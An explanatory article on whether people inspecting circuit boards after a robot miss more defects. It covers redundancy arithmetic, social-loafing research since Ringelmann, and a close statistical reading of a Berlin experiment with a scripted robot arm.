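# Social loafing in human-robot inspection: do people miss more errors when a robot has checked first?

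## Why work is checked twice, and what social loafing is

Some factories inspect the same product twice, first by machine and then by eye. For example, a robot arm with a camera moves over a circuit board and marks anything that looks like a crack, a scratch or a bad solder joint. A person, the second checker, then searches the same board, marks any defects the robot missed and deletes any marks it put in the wrong place. The factory relies on the second checker to search about as well as a solo inspector, someone who inspects the board alone.

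A second checker may be less careful than someone checking alone. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often put less effort into a task done in a team than into the same task done alone, an effect they call social loafing. Most of the research concerns teams of people. Whether people also put in less effort when a robot has already checked the work is a newer question. It matters because the person checking second needs to catch the defects the robot missed.

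### Misses and false alarms

An inspector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real defect left unmarked, and a false alarm is a mark where there is no defect. In proofreading, overlooking a typo is a miss, and "correcting" a word that was already right is a false alarm.

In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues explain that a miss in manufacturing can send a faulty part out of the factory, while a false alarm adds cost and waste. They report that misses are much more common than false alarms, and that most inspection tasks show error rates of 20% to 30%. But in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See found a higher rate of false alarms than of misses when 82 inspectors examined 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of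 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones.

Machines make both errors too. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin note in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) that robotic vision systems sometimes miss the finest cracks and sometimes mistake a grain of dust or a trace of oil for a crack. People can often tell cracks from dust or oil fairly well. The reason to have a person check after the robot is that the two are likely to make different mistakes.

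### Ways of arranging a second check

Safety engineers call it redundancy when more than one person or device does the same job so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In parallel redundancy, both checkers monitor the same thing at the same time, as when two officers on a ship monitor the autopilot. In sequential redundancy, they inspect the same items one after the other, as when a second nurse works out a patient's dose after the first has done so. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives both examples.

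Sequential checks also differ in whether the second checker sees the first checker's results. In blinded checking, the results are hidden, as when a second examiner grades an essay without knowing the first grade. If the essay comes with the first examiner's grade and comments, the checking is nonblinded. Hospitals use both forms when two radiologists read the same mammograms.

A double check can easily lose its independence by accident. In *Independent Double Checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) describes a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now knows what answer to expect, so ISMP does not consider this an effective check. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was an essential part of a double check, and three-quarters preferred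 to do the check together.

The circuit-board case is sequential and nonblinded, because the robot's marks are on the image when the person starts to search. This lets the person remove false alarms. But as Cymek points out, a second checker can also verify the marked spots quickly and give less attention to the unmarked areas, which is where any defect the first checker missed lies.

### What two checks should achieve

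The usual argument for a second check is a short piece of probability. Suppose each checker misses a share *m* of the defects, and suppose that one checker's misses have no connection with the other's. Both will then miss the same defect with probability *m* × *m*, and the pair will find

1 − *m*²

of all defects. With *n* checkers the share is 1 − *m*ⁿ. Cymek works this through for checkers who each find 70%, so that *m* is 0.3. Two of them find 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and three find 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

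Suppose there are 100 defects and each checker finds 70% of those that remain. The first finds 70 and leaves 30. The second finds 21 and leaves nine, and a third finds about six of those. Each extra checker does a full round of work but finds fewer defects than the one before, and a very good first checker leaves far fewer for the second to find. If a robot checks first and finds 95 of the 100, the second checker can find at most five more.

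False alarms build up by the same rule if either checker can reject a part. Two inspectors with the scores See measured, working independently, would together catch about 98% of the defective parts (1 − 0.15²), but they would also reject about 58% of the good ones (1 − 0.65²).

ISMP uses the same kind of multiplication for medicines. If staff make an error in 10% of cases and a double check catches 95% of errors, the rate falls to 0.5%. This result depends on the 95% figure, which comes from studies in pharmacies. ISMP also lists a simulation in which a second nurse, using a checklist with no prompt to verify the patient's identity, caught 15% of wrong-patient errors. At that rate, the 10% would fall only to 8.5%. A 2019 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking medicines before giving them reduces errors more than single checking.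 ISMP discusses the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* and still recommends using double checks selectively.

### Why the sum can fail

The figure of 91% depends on the assumption that the two checkers' misses are unconnected. Without that assumption the share a pair finds is

1 − *m* × *c*

where *c* is the chance that the second checker misses a defect *given that the first checker has already missed it*. The simple formula assumes that *c* equals *m*. In practice *c* is often larger, and there are two quite different reasons for this.

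Some defects are hard for everybody to spot. A faint scratch that escaped the first checker is more likely than the average scratch to escape the second, even if neither checker knows about the other. ISMP makes the same point about badly designed drug labels, since a label that misled the first person can also mislead the second. Arithmetic slips are different, because a second person will rarely make the same one.

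The other reason is that the second checker may search the board less thoroughly if they know that someone competent has already searched it. This would be social loafing, and it would raise *c* for every kind of defect, including easy ones.

Engineers who estimate the risk of human error in nuclear plants have a standard way to allow for such connections, from a 1983 handbook on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations come down to one:

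*c* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

The degree of dependence, *a*, ranges from 0, where an earlier failure makes no difference, to 1, where it guarantees a second failure. The handbook sets *a* at 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 for the levels in between. With *m* = 0.3, the equation gives these results for a pair of checkers.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Share of defects the pair finds |
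|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 91% |
| Low | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | 40% | 88% |
| High | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 70% |

In the last row, the second check adds nothing. It is unclear which row fits a real workplace. Yang and Park note that the handbook's values had no documented technical basis, although engineers have used them for four decades. They made their own first estimates from student operators carrying out successive steps on a simulated reactor, and these ranged from about 20% to 100% depending on the pair of steps. Each estimate rests on 16 trials or fewer and concerns one person's consecutive actions, so the results are weak evidence about two inspectors, though they suggest that a single fixed value is unlikely to be right.

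Suppose the second checker relaxes and finds 15 of the 30 defects the first one missed, instead of 21. The pair then finds 85 of the 100 defects. That is still more than one checker would find, so a factory that looked only at the total might be satisfied. But if both checkers relax because each relies on the other, and their detection rates fall from 70% to 45%, together they will find about 70% of the defects, the same as one careful checker working alone.

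### Where the idea of social loafing comes from

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, made the first measurements in the 1880s, when he recorded how much force men exerted as they pushed or pulled a load. For a long time psychologists knew his results only from a brief German summary published in 1927. According to that summary, people pulling on a rope in pairs reached 93% of the sum of their individual efforts, groups of three reached 85%, and groups of eight reached only 49%.

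These figures do not show that anybody was slacking, because eight people on a rope can waste force by pulling at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions, even if everyone is straining. In *Ringelmann rediscovered*, Kravitz and Martin (1986) found from the original article that Ringelmann attributed the shortfall to poor coordination, although he was aware that motivation might play a part.

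No one separated the two until the 1970s. In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) first repeated the rope pulling with 102 male students, using a wooden frame with footrests and a strain gauge. Pairs pulled at 91% of their individual capacity, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. A second study removed coordination as a factor. Each student wore a blindfold and took the front position on the rope, with up to five supposed teammates behind him. The teammates worked for the experimenters and did not pull. They grunted now and then, and the one directly behind the student swayed the rope an inch or two so that it felt as if others were on it.

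No student became suspicious. Each was pulling alone, so no effort could be lost to bad timing between partners, but their pull still fell to 85% of the solo level when they believed they were in a group of three. It was 86% in a supposed group of six, so almost all of the drop came with the first two imaginary partners. This early drop is the relevant part for a second checker, who has only one partner.

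Five years later, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) named the effect social loafing in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They noted that in the blindfold study, students who were not pulling had stood and watched, so a student who pulled alone had the largest audience. People may have tried harder alone because more people were watching, rather than eased off in groups. The new experiments measured noise instead of rope pulling. Groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or together, while a meter recorded the sound. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their individual capacities, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%.

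Groups that shout together also lose volume to poor coordination, because sound waves partly cancel and voices peak at different moments. In a second experiment, the students therefore wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they could not hear themselves or anyone else. On some trials, the experimenters led one student to believe that others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone. The number of people in the room stayed the same throughout. Students who believed they had one partner shouted at 82% of their solo intensity, and those who believed they had five shouted at 74%. Real pairs and sixes in the same experiment reached 66% and 36%. Latané and colleagues concluded that about half of the loss came from reduced effort and the rest from poor coordination. In their figures, reduced effort explains slightly more than half of the loss for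 pairs (18 of 34 points) and about 41% for sixes (26 of 64).

So people try less hard when they believe others are sharing the work, even if they believe they have only one partner. It is less clear how far this applies to inspection, because the tasks were short bursts of physical exertion by male students, and nobody could tell from a group's total how hard any one member had tried. Later studies summarised by Cymek found that people loaf more when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when a partner performs well and when the partners' contributions duplicate each other.

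Effort is also harder to measure in inspection than in rope pulling. On a rope, effort and result are nearly the same thing, and a strain gauge measures both. Most of an inspector's effort is invisible. Researchers can time the search and record how much of the board the inspector looked at, but an inspector can look straight at a scratch without noticing it, or skip half a board and miss nothing because that half had no defects. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for a drop in effort and a drop in detections.

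The remaining questions are whether people who check after a robot try less hard than they would alone, as they do with human partners, and whether they find fewer of the defects the robot missed. The Berlin experiment gives a first answer to the second question. *Lean back or lean in?* reports that people who checked after the robot found on average 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five.

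## What theories of group effort predict for someone checking after a robot

The Berlin study found a difference in detections. Knowing when people loaf helps in judging whether a difference in effort lies behind it. Psychologists mostly assume that people make an effort when they expect it to achieve something they care about. On that view, having a partner can make effort less worthwhile, but in some conditions it can make effort more worthwhile.

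### The collective effort model

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams published the collective effort model in 1993 in *Social loafing*, a review of the research that followed the rope-pulling and shouting experiments. They based it on expectancy theory, which work psychologists had used since the 1960s to explain why people try harder at some jobs than at others. In the model, a person's effort on a shared task depends on three links. Trying harder must improve the person's own performance, that improvement must improve the group's result, and the group's result must bring something the person values, such as pay, praise, pride in the team or circuit boards that work.

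As a formula, effort rises and falls with

*E* × *I* × *V*

where *E* is the expectation that trying harder improves one's own performance, *I* is how far that performance changes the group's result, and *V* is the value of the result to the person. Nobody has natural units for these, so the formula is shorthand. The multiplication matters, though, because if any one term is close to zero the product is too, however large the others are.

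Instrumentality (*I*), the degree to which a person's effort affects the result, is highest for a solo inspector because the result is whatever they find. A second checker may be just as good at spotting defects and care just as much about faulty boards. But if the robot has already marked nearly every defect, finding those defects again doesn't change the result, so *I* is lower.

Karau and Williams also pooled 78 studies. On average, people put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort in groups than alone. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person working alone tried harder than about two-thirds of the people working in groups.

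A newer and larger analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), combined 622 effect sizes with a total sample of 320,632 and found that teamwork by itself had no average effect on effort. The choice of studies may partly explain this result. In TU Dortmund's *Teamarbeit und Motivation* (2021), Torka explains that researchers had usually looked only for gains in motivation or only for losses, and that her team combined the two literatures. The 0.44 figure probably measures the loss in the kind of experiment that psychologists designed to look for one.

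In the 2021 analysis, whether people worked harder or less hard in teams than alone depended on how dispensable their contributions were, whether others could evaluate those contributions, and whether team members could compare themselves with one another. The meaningfulness of the task made no difference, which surprised Torka and colleagues and is a little hard to reconcile with any model in which the value of the result drives effort.

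### When people loaf and when they try harder

Evaluation potential is the extent to which others can identify and judge a person's own contribution, and raising it can eliminate loafing. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, describes a later shouting experiment in which Williams, Harkins and Latané gave each blindfolded student a separate microphone and said it would measure that student's volume on every trial. The students then shouted as loudly when they believed they were in a group as when they were alone.

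Harkins and Jackson (1985) found, however, that identifying each person's contribution increased effort only when the contributions could also be compared. They asked students to list as many uses as they could for a knife. Some students believed that the experimenters would count each list separately, and others believed that all the lists would be pooled. Half of each group also believed that everyone had the same object, while the rest believed that each person had a different one. Students who expected separate counts listed more uses than those who expected pooling, but only if they thought everyone had the same object.

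Inspection software can easily record which marks the robot made and which the person added, so a second checker's contribution is identifiable, but it is much harder to evaluate. A second checker who adds no marks to a batch may have searched badly, or the robot may have missed nothing. Because the number of marks they add depends on what the robot missed, a supervisor cannot sensibly compare it with a solo inspector's count.

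Better records of each person's work may not prevent loafing either. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, ran three experiments in which every member was identifiable, and found that people still reduced their effort when the group could do without them. Their first experiment showed no effect of group size, which they attributed to a flaw in the procedure. When they corrected the flaw in the second experiment, effort fell as groups grew.

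On a disjunctive task, a group receives its best member's score, and on a conjunctive task, its worst member's. Shepperd describes an experiment in which students blew air in pairs. Those who thought they were the weaker partner tried harder when the worst score counted, while those who thought they were the stronger partner tried harder when the best score counted. Kerr and Bruun called easing off in this way free riding and used the term social loafing only for losses of effort due to anonymity. Under the usual, broader definition, free riding is a form of social loafing.

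Finding defects is a disjunctive task, because the pair catches a defect if either member does. If the robot is the better detector, the person is in the position of the weaker student whose score will not count. But the robot will not delete its own false alarms, so removing them depends on the person's judgement. The theory therefore predicts that people will check the marked spots carefully and search less thoroughly everywhere else.

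The old experiment closest to inspection points to a milder conclusion. Harkins and Petty (1982) had students watch for signals on a television screen divided into four quadrants. Some believed three other people were watching the same quadrant, and others believed they alone were responsible for theirs. Students made more errors only when their work was both anonymous and duplicated by others. Identifiable students made few errors even when three others were supposedly doing the same job.

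A second checker whose marks are recorded should keep searching properly if Harkins and Petty's result applies to work with a robot, but should make less effort if Kerr and Bruun's does. The partner's skill may explain why the two results differ. The three strangers in Harkins and Petty's study might all have missed a signal, whereas the weaker students in Kerr and Bruun's pairs believed their partner was better than they were. A robot with a long record of correct marks seems more like the better partner than like the three strangers.

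People also react to what they expect of a partner. In an experiment by Kerr (1983), students pumped air towards a target, and those with a capable, hard-working partner did less than students working alone. Students with a capable partner who slacked off also did less, apparently because they did not want to be exploited. Psychologists call this second reaction the sucker effect.

People may instead work harder on a group task when they expect a partner to do badly. Williams and Karau (1991) found this effect, called social compensation, in three experiments. In one, people who generally distrusted others worked harder because they expected less of a co-worker. In another, participants worked harder after a co-worker announced that he would not try hard on a task described as related to intelligence. In the last, participants compensated for a partner who seemed incapable only if they cared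 about the group's result, and otherwise put in less effort.

*Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks* reviews later work suggesting that people compensate most readily when they attribute a partner's poor results to lack of ability. People checking after a bad robot should therefore be more inclined to compensate. A robot that misses cracks seems unable to detect them, and an inspector would have little reason to feel exploited by it.

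### Why the last person in line might work harder

There is a serious argument that someone checking after a robot would work harder than they would alone. *Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks* also cites several studies in which people who contributed late in a sequence did this, often because they felt the result now depended on them. A second checker might feel the same way, because they are the last person who can stop a faulty board from leaving the factory.

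The paper's own experiment measured effort directly by having 88 women at Loyola University Chicago squeeze a grip meter to hold up a heavy marker on a screen, either alone or in pairs. In the pairs, one woman earned the team's points by lifting the heavy marker while her partner kept a lighter one off the baseline. The software scaled the force to each woman's own strength, so neither partner was the weak one. The women put more effort into the same heavy-marker task as part of a team than alone.

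Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races and reported extra effort in teams (*On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*). In *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they studied it mostly in laboratories.

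Findings from relay swimming may not apply well to inspection. Any time a relay swimmer gains comes off the team's total, but a second checker's extra care improves the result only on the few boards where the robot missed something. If those boards are rare enough, being last in line may have little effect on how hard the checker tries.

### What a careful search is worth

Each batch of 80 boards in the Berlin experiment contained 24 defects. A solo inspector has all 24 to find. Behind a robot that catches 95% of them, a second checker has on average

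24 × 0.05 = 1.2

left to find.

Suppose a careful search of the batch takes 15 minutes and finds 80% of the unmarked defects, while a quick search takes half as long and finds 50%. A solo inspector who searches carefully finds 19.2 defects instead of 12, so the extra seven and a half minutes yield 7.2 more defects, or roughly one a minute. A second checker who searches carefully finds 0.96 defects instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.36 for the same extra time. At that rate, finding one more defect takes about 21 minutes of extra searching.

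| Share of defects the robot catches | Defects left in 80 boards | Extra defects a careful search finds | Extra minutes per extra defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 24 | 7.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.2 | 0.36 | 21 |
| 99% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 104 |

The search times and detection rates are invented, but the ratio does not depend on them. If the robot catches a share *r* of the defects, the return on careful search falls to 1 − *r* of what it was, or a twentieth if the robot catches 95%.

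The cost of a missed defect determines whether the extra time is still worth spending. If an inspector's time costs €30 an hour, seven and a half minutes cost €3.75. Careful search is then worthwhile for the solo inspector if a missed defect costs more than about 52 cents, and for the second checker if it costs more than about €10.40. With boards that cost €5 to replace, the solo inspector should search carefully and the second checker should search quickly, so less effort after the robot would be a reasonable choice rather than a lapse. With aircraft boards, where a missed crack could cost far more than €10, both should search carefully. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has formally modeled a similar trade-off for people working with AI.

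The calculation is made from the factory's point of view, and the inspector may see it differently. Searching carefully is tedious and tires the inspector's eyes, but a missed defect harms the factory or its customers. A quick search can therefore suit the inspector even when it is worse for everyone else. Rewards for the team's result can bring these interests closer together. Shepperd and Wright found in 1989 that when a good group score let people skip a dull memory task, those whose contributions were anonymous worked as hard as individuals did.

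A second checker also has to estimate how accurate the robot is, and that estimate depends on how carefully they search. With the figures above, the robot makes 22.8 correct marks per batch. A careful searcher adds about one more, so the robot appears to catch 96%. A quick searcher adds 0.6, so it appears to catch 97%. Searching less carefully therefore makes the robot look slightly better than it is, and the reduced effort seems slightly more justified. Even a perfect searcher would find nothing new in about 29% of batches (0.95²⁴), assuming that the robot's misses fall at random.

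People may not actually make such calculations. They may gradually search faster as the hours pass without finding an error. Cymek notes that psychologists have not settled whether loafing is conscious, and that the answer affects the remedy. Warnings might help people who do not notice that they are easing off, but are less likely to help someone who has decided that careful search is not worth it. Asking people may not settle the question, because Torka and colleagues found that people's own reports reflected their effort gains in teams but not their losses.

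### Does a theory about people apply to a robot?

Theories of group effort may apply to work with robots because people can treat machines as teammates. *Lean back or lean in?* summarises a 1996 experiment by Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon as showing that people easily come to see a computer as a team partner. Telling people that they are working with a machine, and that others will evaluate them jointly on a shared outcome, should be enough to create a team. A factory could easily tell its workers both things. Other researchers have found that people are polite to machines and assign them a gender. Riether and colleagues (2012) found that a robot's presence affected performance on simple and complex tasks much as a person's did.

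This is suggestive, but politeness takes almost no effort, so people can treat a machine socially in small ways without letting it affect how hard they work.

The main doubt is that a robot cannot judge its partner or resent one who slacks. Onnasch and Panayotidis, who ran an earlier experiment with a robot partner, expected this to make loafing worse, because people would feel less pressure to justify their performance to a robot than to a person. A lack of group loyalty could also make loafing worse, since few people are likely to feel loyal to a robot arm. Students at a secretarial school typed more slowly in groups with randomly chosen classmates than alone, but tended to type faster than individuals when grouped with friends.

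In Harkins's experiments, the person who might evaluate the work was usually the experimenter rather than a partner. Someone checking after a robot still has a supervisor who might evaluate their work, so replacing a human colleague with a robot removes only one possible evaluator.

A robot may also remove the social element altogether, since people working with a machine have no colleague to disappoint and no reason to fear being exploited. They may still search less carefully because few defects are left to find. A solo inspector would have the same reason to ease off if a supplier started sending better boards. If that inspector eases off as much as someone checking after a robot, "social loafing" is a misleading name for the effect, even if the effect is real.

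### Predictions that experiments can test

- If loafing explains the missed defects, second checkers should put in measurably less effort than solo inspectors, for example by searching for less time or covering less of the board. A drop in detections alone would also fit other explanations, such as automation complacency.
- The gap should widen as people learn how reliable the robot is. The Berlin researchers predicted this before they ran their study.
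- Behind a robot that often misses defects, the gap should shrink, and people who care about the result may even search harder than they would alone.
- Effort should fall mainly in the unmarked areas, since the second checker still decides what happens to each mark.
- If anonymity is the cause, holding people to account for the defects they personally miss should restore their effort. If the cause is that their effort seems unnecessary, accountability should help less.
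- A human partner and a robot with identical records should produce the same drop if only the return on search matters. A larger drop behind the robot would suggest that people work partly to avoid a colleague's judgement.
- Solo inspectors who receive boards with very few defects should keep up their effort if the drop needs a partner, and should ease off too if it does not.
- If being last in line matters most, second checkers should search harder than solo inspectors, which is the opposite of social loafing.

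Small experiments can easily miss such differences. If the true effect is the 0.44 standard deviations that Karau and Williams found, researchers comparing two separate groups need about 80 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

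## The circuit-board experiment with a robot called Panda

In *Lean back or lean in?*, the Berlin psychologists Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch predicted that people checking circuit boards after a robot would search less of each board, and for less time, than people checking alone, and would find fewer defects as a result. They also expected second checkers to put in even less effort as they saw how rarely the robot made a mistake. The second checkers did find fewer defects, but the researchers found no significant drop in either measure of effort.

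### The task and the two groups

Forty-four students took part for course credits, and the researchers analysed the results of 42 of them, 21 women and 21 men aged 22 to 30. Every student inspected the same 320 images of circuit boards, four at a time on a computer screen, in four blocks of 80. Each block contained 24 defects (cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults) spread over 21 boards, so about three boards in four had none. An image of a faultless board stayed on the screen for comparison.

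The boards appeared blurred, and students had to move a small square over the image with the mouse to sharpen the part inside it. The square was a fifth as wide as the image, so it would show about 4% of a roughly square image at a time. The software recorded how much of each board a student uncovered and how long they took. The researchers preferred this to eye-tracking because they wanted students to feel less closely watched.

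Of the 42 students, 22 worked as solo inspectors and 20 as second checkers, the only split that fits the published averages. The researchers had excluded two other students, both second checkers, under rules set in advance. One regularly worked with electronic parts. The other marked over each of the robot's marks and found none of the defects it had missed, which suggested that she had misunderstood the task. Excluding her narrowed the gap between the groups, because her score of zero would have lowered the second checkers' average from 3.3 defects to 3.1.

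The researchers recruited the two groups through separate listings in the university's participant pool, one for a "Human–robot-collaboration study" and one for a "Visual-inspection study". They mention no random assignment. Students who sign up for a study of visual inspection may be better at spotting small faults, or more interested in it, than those who sign up for a study about robots. That alone could produce a gap in detections. In her later experiments with human pairs, Cymek assigned people to groups at random.

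### A robot that inspected nothing

Panda is an industrial robot arm. Every student in both groups walked past it on the way in and then watched a demonstration. The arm held a webcam in its gripper, moved along a tray of nine circuit boards and paused about 10 cm above each one. A cable ran from the robot to the student's computer, and two boxes next to it were labelled for new and inspected boards. The student then sat behind a partition and could hear but not see the experimenter supplying the robot with fresh trays.

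Panda had no software for recognising defects, so the researchers scripted the red marks that second checkers saw on their boards. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks. In block 4 they covered 19 of 24, leaving five unmarked as the test. Over the whole session, the robot therefore appeared to catch 91 of 96 defects, or 94.8%. The script included no false alarms, although the experimenter had told second checkers to remove any wrong marks.

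A real robot with the same overall accuracy would be unlikely to make its mistakes in this order. If it had the same small chance of missing each defect, it would catch all of the first 72 only about 2% of the time. The scripted robot is closer to a machine that works perfectly for an hour and then develops a fault, such as a dirty lens. That happens in factories, but second checkers might behave differently behind a robot that occasionally misses defects from the start.

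The solo inspectors also worked while the robot was running, but they believed it was inspecting a different set of boards. The noise or novelty of a robot in the room therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups. But the groups still differed in several ways. Second checkers saw marks on the boards, a photograph of Panda and the heading "Double-Check", and the experimenter asked them to achieve the best possible team result. Solo inspectors saw the heading "Quality Control" and had instructions to find as many defects as they could. A group that saw the marks but heard nothing about a robot teammate would have helped to show whether the marks or the teammate made the difference.

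### How hard the students searched

Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, with the average staying between 87.5% and 92%. It fell slightly over time, perhaps because students learned that defects never appeared in certain places. As the session went on, second checkers uncovered a little less than solo inspectors, but neither the overall difference (*p* = .395) nor the difference in trend (*p* = .180) was significant. The *p* value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there is no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below .05.

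Search time fell much more steeply. Students took about 25 minutes over the first 80 boards, or 19 seconds per board. They took 20 minutes over the next 80 and 15 minutes over each of the last two blocks, or 11 seconds per board. The researchers attributed this to practice. Solo inspectors and second checkers both sped up, and they did not differ significantly in search time (*p* = .708) or in its trend (*p* = .578). The researchers did not find the extra decline they had predicted among second checkers.

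These tests cover only blocks 1 to 3, because the researchers left out block 4, in which the robot failed. The test of detections covers only block 4. The effort tests would therefore miss a difference in effort between the groups that appeared only in block 4. However, the average search times for that block look much the same in both groups, which makes a large difference unlikely.

A sample of 42 is also too small to rule out a moderate difference in effort. The published result for uncovered area works out to a deficit of about 0.27 standard deviations for the second checkers, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Karau and Williams found an average loss of effort in groups of 0.44 standard deviations, so the data are compatible with anything from no loafing to twice that average.

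After the session, the students rated four statements on a seven-point scale. Both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search, and they thought they had done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. Their answers were near the middle of the scale on whether they had made a little less effort as time went on. None of the four ratings differed significantly between the groups (all *p* > .14). The students had received no feedback, so second checkers who had missed several defects had no way of knowing it. The ratings also cover the whole 90 minutes, so a student who lost concentration only towards the end could honestly report high effort.

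### The five missed defects

Solo inspectors found an average of 4.23 of the five defects that the robot left unmarked in block 4, and second checkers found 3.30. In total, solo inspectors found 93 of a possible 110 (85%) and second checkers found 66 of a possible 100.

The second checkers' scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.59 compared with 0.92 for the solo inspectors. The published averages and standard deviations imply that between nine and 12 of the 22 solo inspectors found all five, while at least one second checker found no more than one. The lower average might therefore reflect a slight lapse by most second checkers or a serious lapse by a few. Factory managers would want to know which, because they could retrain or reassign a few people more easily than redesign the job for everyone.

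The five defects were of about average difficulty. Solo inspectors found 85% of them, close to the 80% they found of all defects in the experiment. The paper gives the overall figure as 19.27 defects "out of 96", which would be only 20%. This must be the average per block, because 19.27 out of the 24 defects in a block is 80%.

Defects that are hard for everybody to see cannot explain the gap, because both groups searched for the same five defects on the same boards. Solo inspectors missed 15% of them and second checkers missed 34%. Put into the THERP equation that nuclear engineers use, these figures give a degree of dependence of

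*a* = (0.34 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.22

This lies between the handbook's "moderate" level (1/7) and its "high" level (1/2). The estimate is very rough: given the uncertainty in the gap, it could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.4.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

The researchers compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney *U* test, which uses the rank order of the scores instead of their averages, because the scores did not follow a bell curve and were more spread out in one group than in the other. Pairing each of the 22 solo inspectors with each of the 20 second checkers gives 440 pairs. The second checker had the higher score in 148.5 of these pairs (34%), counting each tie as half a pair.

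The published results, *U* = 148.5, *Z* = −1.83, *p* = .029 and *r* = .292, are not quite consistent with each other. *Z* measures how far the result lies from what chance would produce. It determines both *p* and the effect size *r*, which is *Z* divided by the square root of the number of participants. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in the predicted direction.

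| *Z* | One-sided *p* | Two-sided *p* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.83 (as published) | .034 | .067 | .282 |
| −1.89 | .029 | .059 | .292 |

The published *p* and *r* both match *Z* = −1.89, so the −1.83 is probably a misprint. With either *Z*, the *p* value is one-sided, although the paper does not label it as such. On a conventional two-sided test, the difference in detections would narrowly miss significance. Cymek's 2024 paper also reports an unlabelled one-sided value (*Z* = −1.81, *p* = .035).

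A one-sided test is legitimate if researchers commit to it before they see the data. The Berlin researchers preregistered the study on the Open Science Framework, a public archive where scientists can record their plans in advance, and they predicted that second checkers would do worse. This makes a one-sided test defensible, particularly if the preregistered plan specified one. But most readers will assume that an unlabelled *p* of .029 is two-sided and overestimate the strength of the evidence.

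Another standard test, Welch's *t*, compares the averages directly and allows for unequal spread. It gives a more favourable result from the published averages and standard deviations, with a two-sided *p* of about .03 and a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.1 to 1.8 defects. The *U* test is the more cautious choice for scores that bunch at the top of a short scale, but a statistician could reasonably defend either. The result is so close to the threshold that whether it counts as significant depends on the choice of test.

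The researchers had calculated that their sample was large enough to detect large differences between the groups. They found a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, and in a sample of this size, only a gap of about 0.6 or more can reach two-sided significance. If the true effect is 0.44 standard deviations, an experiment like this one would detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time, and would overestimate its size whenever it did. A larger replication may well find a gap of less than one defect in five.

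Five defects are also a coarse measure. A single lapse of attention lowers a student's score by 20 percentage points, and about half of the solo inspectors found all five, so the test could not show how much better they might have been than the second checkers. The published results give only the totals, so we can't tell whether second checkers missed each defect about equally often or had trouble with one or two in particular.

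### What the robot and the second checker found together

The second checkers' lapses lowered the overall result only slightly, because the robot had already marked 91 of the 96 defects. The second checkers found an average of 3.3 more, for a total of 94.3. If they had searched as well as the solo inspectors, the total would have been 95.2. These figures assume that nobody deleted a correct mark.

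| Who inspects | Defects found out of 96 | Share found | Missed per 10,000 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo inspector | 77.1 | 80.3% | 1,970 |
| Robot alone | 91 | 94.8% | 520 |
| Robot, then a second checker as observed | 94.3 | 98.2% | 180 |
| Robot, then a second checker as good as a solo inspector | 95.2 | 99.2% | 80 |

The last two rows differ by only one percentage point, but that means about twice as many defects leave the factory. The pair still does far better than a person alone.

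The robot was fictional, and the researchers chose its 94.8% detection rate. A robot that caught fewer defects would have given the team a smaller advantage over a solo inspector. Even so, the team would do better than a solo inspector as long as the robot caught more than roughly half of the defects, assuming second checkers always missed a third of those it left. The robot saved no labour in this experiment, because second checkers spent as long on each board as solo inspectors did, but the number of missed defects fell from about 19 to fewer than two.

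In block 4, the robot marked only 79% of the defects, slightly fewer than a typical person inspecting alone would find. The robot and the person together found 22.3 out of 24, or 93%, and would have found 97% if the person had been fully attentive. The loss from inattention was largest when the robot had started to fail, which is when a human check is most useful.

### Did the second checkers make less effort?

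The students who checked second found fewer defects without a measurable drop in effort. The researchers suggest that they kept moving the mouse over the board but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They connect this with inattentive processing, which Onnasch and two other colleagues had described in a 2012 study of people working with an automated aid. The researchers thought it unlikely that the students had searched too fast, because solo inspectors worked at a similar speed and found most of the defects.

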